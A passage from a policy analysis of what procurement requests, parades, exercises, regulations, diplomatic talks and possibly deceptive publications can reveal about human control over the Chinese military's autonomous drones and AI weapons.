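- It largely leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET planned to cover separately, and the collection contains no major weapons systems. The shortage of requests about firing is therefore weak evidence that the PLA isn't buying such technology.
- The researchers did not count requests by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks. Nobody can use the study to calculate what share of the PLA's AI effort goes to targeting.
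- The word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object that a sensor is looking for.
- The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withheld citations because of their sensitivity. Readers can ask them about sources but cannot check the documents independently.
- A request does not show that anyone delivered a working product.

Companies may not deliver what they promise, either. In February 2026 the PLA banned a 266-person technology firm from military procurement for a year for submitting falsified bidding materials. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), an article in *The Diplomat*, calls such violations common. Recorded Future warns that developers and sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate their products' performance in patents and sales brochures.

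The most useful request would describe what a weapon does when an operator fails to respond. Software that cancelled the attack after ten seconds without a response would give the operator much more control than software that went ahead. Even this description would show only how an operator can control the weapon, not when the PLA's rules allow the operator to open fire.

### Equipment, exercises, regulations and talks

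Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul describe the September 2025 parade in Beijing, where the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and jets designed to fly beside piloted aircraft. The display is hard evidence that these machines exist. Spectators could judge a drone's size and perhaps what weapons it carries, but not whether its software waits for human approval. Engineers could also change that software after the parade without altering the drone's appearance.

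Exercises might show more about human control. T2COM G-2 (2026), an intelligence office of the U.S. Army, explains that PLA training outlines list the tasks each kind of unit must be able to perform. An outline that required drone crews to practice stopping an attack would be much better evidence than another article about the commander's responsibility. The best exercise to watch would be one in which the crew loses its radio link, because the drone must then return, wait or continue. But PLA media choose which exercises to publicize, and officers may fake the results.

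Foreign soldiers, sailors and pilots can also describe how PLA forces behave. For their study of PLA weaknesses, Jones and colleagues interviewed people from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. Such witnesses may notice that a Chinese crew reacts slowly or seems to wait for orders. But they have mostly seen peacetime encounters, in which a crew has good reason to ask permission before doing anything dangerous.

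Jones and colleagues also judged that dual command could slow the PLA's responses, and that the PLA could struggle to hit targets it had not planned for. These weaknesses give the PLA a reason to automate. They could also mean that its leaders accept slower decisions to keep control, and peacetime behavior alone can't show whether speed or control would matter more to them in a war.

The PLA's regulations on human control would be the most direct evidence, but they are secret. Published rules on other subjects can still help, because organizations rarely ban something that nobody does. For example, the CMC's warning about fabricated training results suggests that it believed units were fabricating them. A published ban on bypassing operator approval would show both that the rule exists and that some units were probably breaking it.

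In talks, outsiders can ask what a text means, as Kulacki did about launch on warning. Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by Chinese researchers. Sun Chenghao, one of the contributors, sees a role for think tanks, scholars and retired officers in such talks. They can explain terms and arguments, but retired officers may not know the current rules, and serving officers may not be free to discuss them.

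In May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Officials can speak for their governments, which makes their answers more authoritative but probably less candid. Sun advised the two countries to build on the principles they already share and not rush into substantive military talks. If they follow that advice, they may promise human control again without discussing what a drone does when it loses contact.

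### Could the texts be deliberate deception?

PLA editors know that foreign analysts read their work, so some texts could be meant to mislead them. Generative AI makes this easier. Recorded Future warned that Chinese counterintelligence could use it to produce convincing false material and make open sources less useful. In November 2023, PLA researchers at AMS likewise warned that foreign competitors could use AI to create fake technical documents.

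The main argument against widespread deception in *PLA Daily* is that Chinese officers read it too. If the newspaper falsely reported that operators must approve every drone strike, when the real rule let drones fire without approval once communications failed, some operators might hesitate or recall their drones at a critical moment. The PLA could correct them through secret orders, but it would have to reach everyone who used or commanded the drones, and each person told would make a leak more likely.

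This argument works best for specific claims. "The commander bears final responsibility" doesn't tell an operator what to do, so the PLA could print it insincerely without confusing anyone about procedure. The vague reassurances that foreigners quote most often are therefore also the easiest to fake. A detailed training instruction in a newspaper for soldiers deserves more trust, because a false one would be much more likely to confuse them about procedure.

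Obscure false documents are easier to plant than a false message that soldiers see every week. A false patent or journal paper might mislead a few foreign specialists but hardly any Chinese drone operators. A false purchase request is more disruptive, because companies might spend weeks preparing bids. But the PLA can keep foreigners ignorant more easily by publishing nothing about its rules for opening fire.

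Even an analyst who was sure that a text was deceptive wouldn't know which way to correct for it. The PLA might exaggerate human control to appear responsible, or exaggerate the speed and independence of its machines to frighten an opponent. Chinese writers have published both kinds of claim, so an analyst can't tell from suspicion alone which is closer to what a drone crew would do in a war.
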